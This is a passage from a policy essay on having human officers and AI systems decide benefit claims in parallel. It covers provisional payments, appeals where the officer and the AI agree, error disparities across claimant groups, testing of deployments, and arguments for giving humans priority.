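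On these figures, provisional payment looks better, particularly because missing a week's payment can harm a claimant more than losing $300 harms the agency. But a claimant who spends the money on food and then loses the review may have to repay it, and Michigan seized claimants' wages and tax refunds over accusations that were mostly false. To avoid creating these debts, the agency could write off provisional payments unless the claimant lied.

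American law gives only partial guidance. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could end welfare payments, but in *Mathews* it allowed disability payments to stop before a hearing. The Court did not decide in either case what an agency owes a new claimant whose first decision is still under internal review. A sensible minimum is to keep paying existing recipients until the review ends. Interim arrangements are harder for licences and visas. An authority can extend a driver's current licence for a month, but it can hardly issue a provisional first licence to someone who may have failed the test.

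Delay can matter more than these sums suggest. Glaze and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on disability benefits. Most claimants who appealed in that period waited more than a year.

### Appeals against two matching answers

Luo argues that appeals in China are becoming less meaningful because a ruling that agrees with the algorithm already carries the algorithm's authority. The same could happen to appeals against refusals on which an officer and an AI agreed. A judge who learns that both refused the claim may see the appeal as two opinions against the claimant's one.

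The agreement deserves less weight when the claim is hard. In the example with easy and hard claims, 4% of all agreed decisions are wrong. Among the hard claims, the officer and the AI agree 1,026 times, and 353 of those decisions, or 34%, are wrong. People are more likely to dispute a refusal when the facts are complicated, so the appeals that reach a judge may look much more like the hard claims.

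An appeal judge should therefore decide from the evidence and not count the agreement between the human and the AI as evidence. Judges also need access to both sets of reasons, because an appellant may have to show what the AI misread. They could form a provisional view before looking at the earlier answers, as reviewers do.

### Groups that wait longer or lose more often

An AI may be less accurate for some groups than for others, perhaps because it handles translated statements badly. Even if reviewers correct most of its mistakes, claimants in those groups wait longer. The table compares three invented groups, with reviewers wrong on 5% of disputes in each.

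| Group | Officer wrong | AI wrong | Both wrong | Sent to review | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most claimants | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 14% | 1.2% |
| Claimants with translated statements | 10% | 20% | 2% | 26% | 3.3% |
| Casual workers with few written records | 20% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 15.5% |

Claimants with translated statements are nearly twice as likely as most other claimants to face a review. An agency would notice this quickly, because it can count reviews by group. It could respond by improving the AI's translations or by giving those reviews priority.

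Casual workers have about 13 times the error rate of most claimants, yet they have the fewest reviews. The officer and the AI both treat a lack of payslips as a lack of work, so they usually agree on the wrong answer. A manager who tried to make the system fair by equalising review rates would have no reason to look at these workers' claims. Only an audit of agreed cases with enough claims from each group would reveal the problem, and the auditors would have to check evidence outside the file.

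Agencies often do not record the characteristics that matter, such as a claimant's first language. They can also miss people who never reach a decision. Luo reports that litigants in China with complex or unusual claims risk rejection by keyword filters at the filing stage. A parallel determination does not protect people whose applications a filter has already rejected.

### Tested AI or priority for people

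Ho and colleagues see more danger in leaving agencies as they are than in adopting AI that has passed proper tests. During the pandemic, some unemployment offices received up to 33 times their usual number of claims, and for much of 2020 over a third of applicants waited more than a month for benefits. Missouri's food-assistance agency relied on people, but it had too few staff to hold the interviews it required, and it denied claimants benefits because they had not been interviewed. A federal court ordered the agency to report on its progress.

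In their view, a proper test checks how staff use the software as well as the software itself. In 1989, the US tax agency tried a system that guided telephone staff through the questions to ask taxpayers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but government auditors found that the agency had not checked whether staff used the system properly, or at all. The budget office refused further money until the agency had done more testing. An agency testing parallel determinations would likewise have to check that officers decide independently of the AI.

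Advocates of human decision-making focus on the individual case rather than average results. EDRi counts Article 22 among the core structural elements of the GDPR, and welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to it. In China, a senior lawyer cited by Caixin wants judges to review the details of each case personally rather than rely on AI summaries. One argument for giving people priority is that a claimant can explain something no form covers, and a person can recognise that it matters. Another is that an agency may test only what is easy to count. Ho and colleagues accept part of this, and want evaluations to cover dignity, transparency and trust as well as accuracy.

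Parallel determinations meet some of the demands on both sides. A person decides every case, and the comparison produces data that an agency can use to test the AI. But the officer may decide entirely from documents, so the design does not guarantee the claimant a hearing. For claims that depend on whether to believe someone, an advocate could reasonably prefer one officer who meets the claimant to an officer and an AI that both work only from documents.

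Public approval is a poor way to settle the argument. In experiments from 2026, even minimal human scrutiny removed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human decisions. People affected by a decision usually cannot tell whether an officer studied the file for half an hour or copied the AI's answer. In the earlier example, copying on 30% of claims raised the number of wrong decisions from 190 to 433, but every claim still had an officer's name on it, so claimants surveyed might well rate the office the same with or without the copying.
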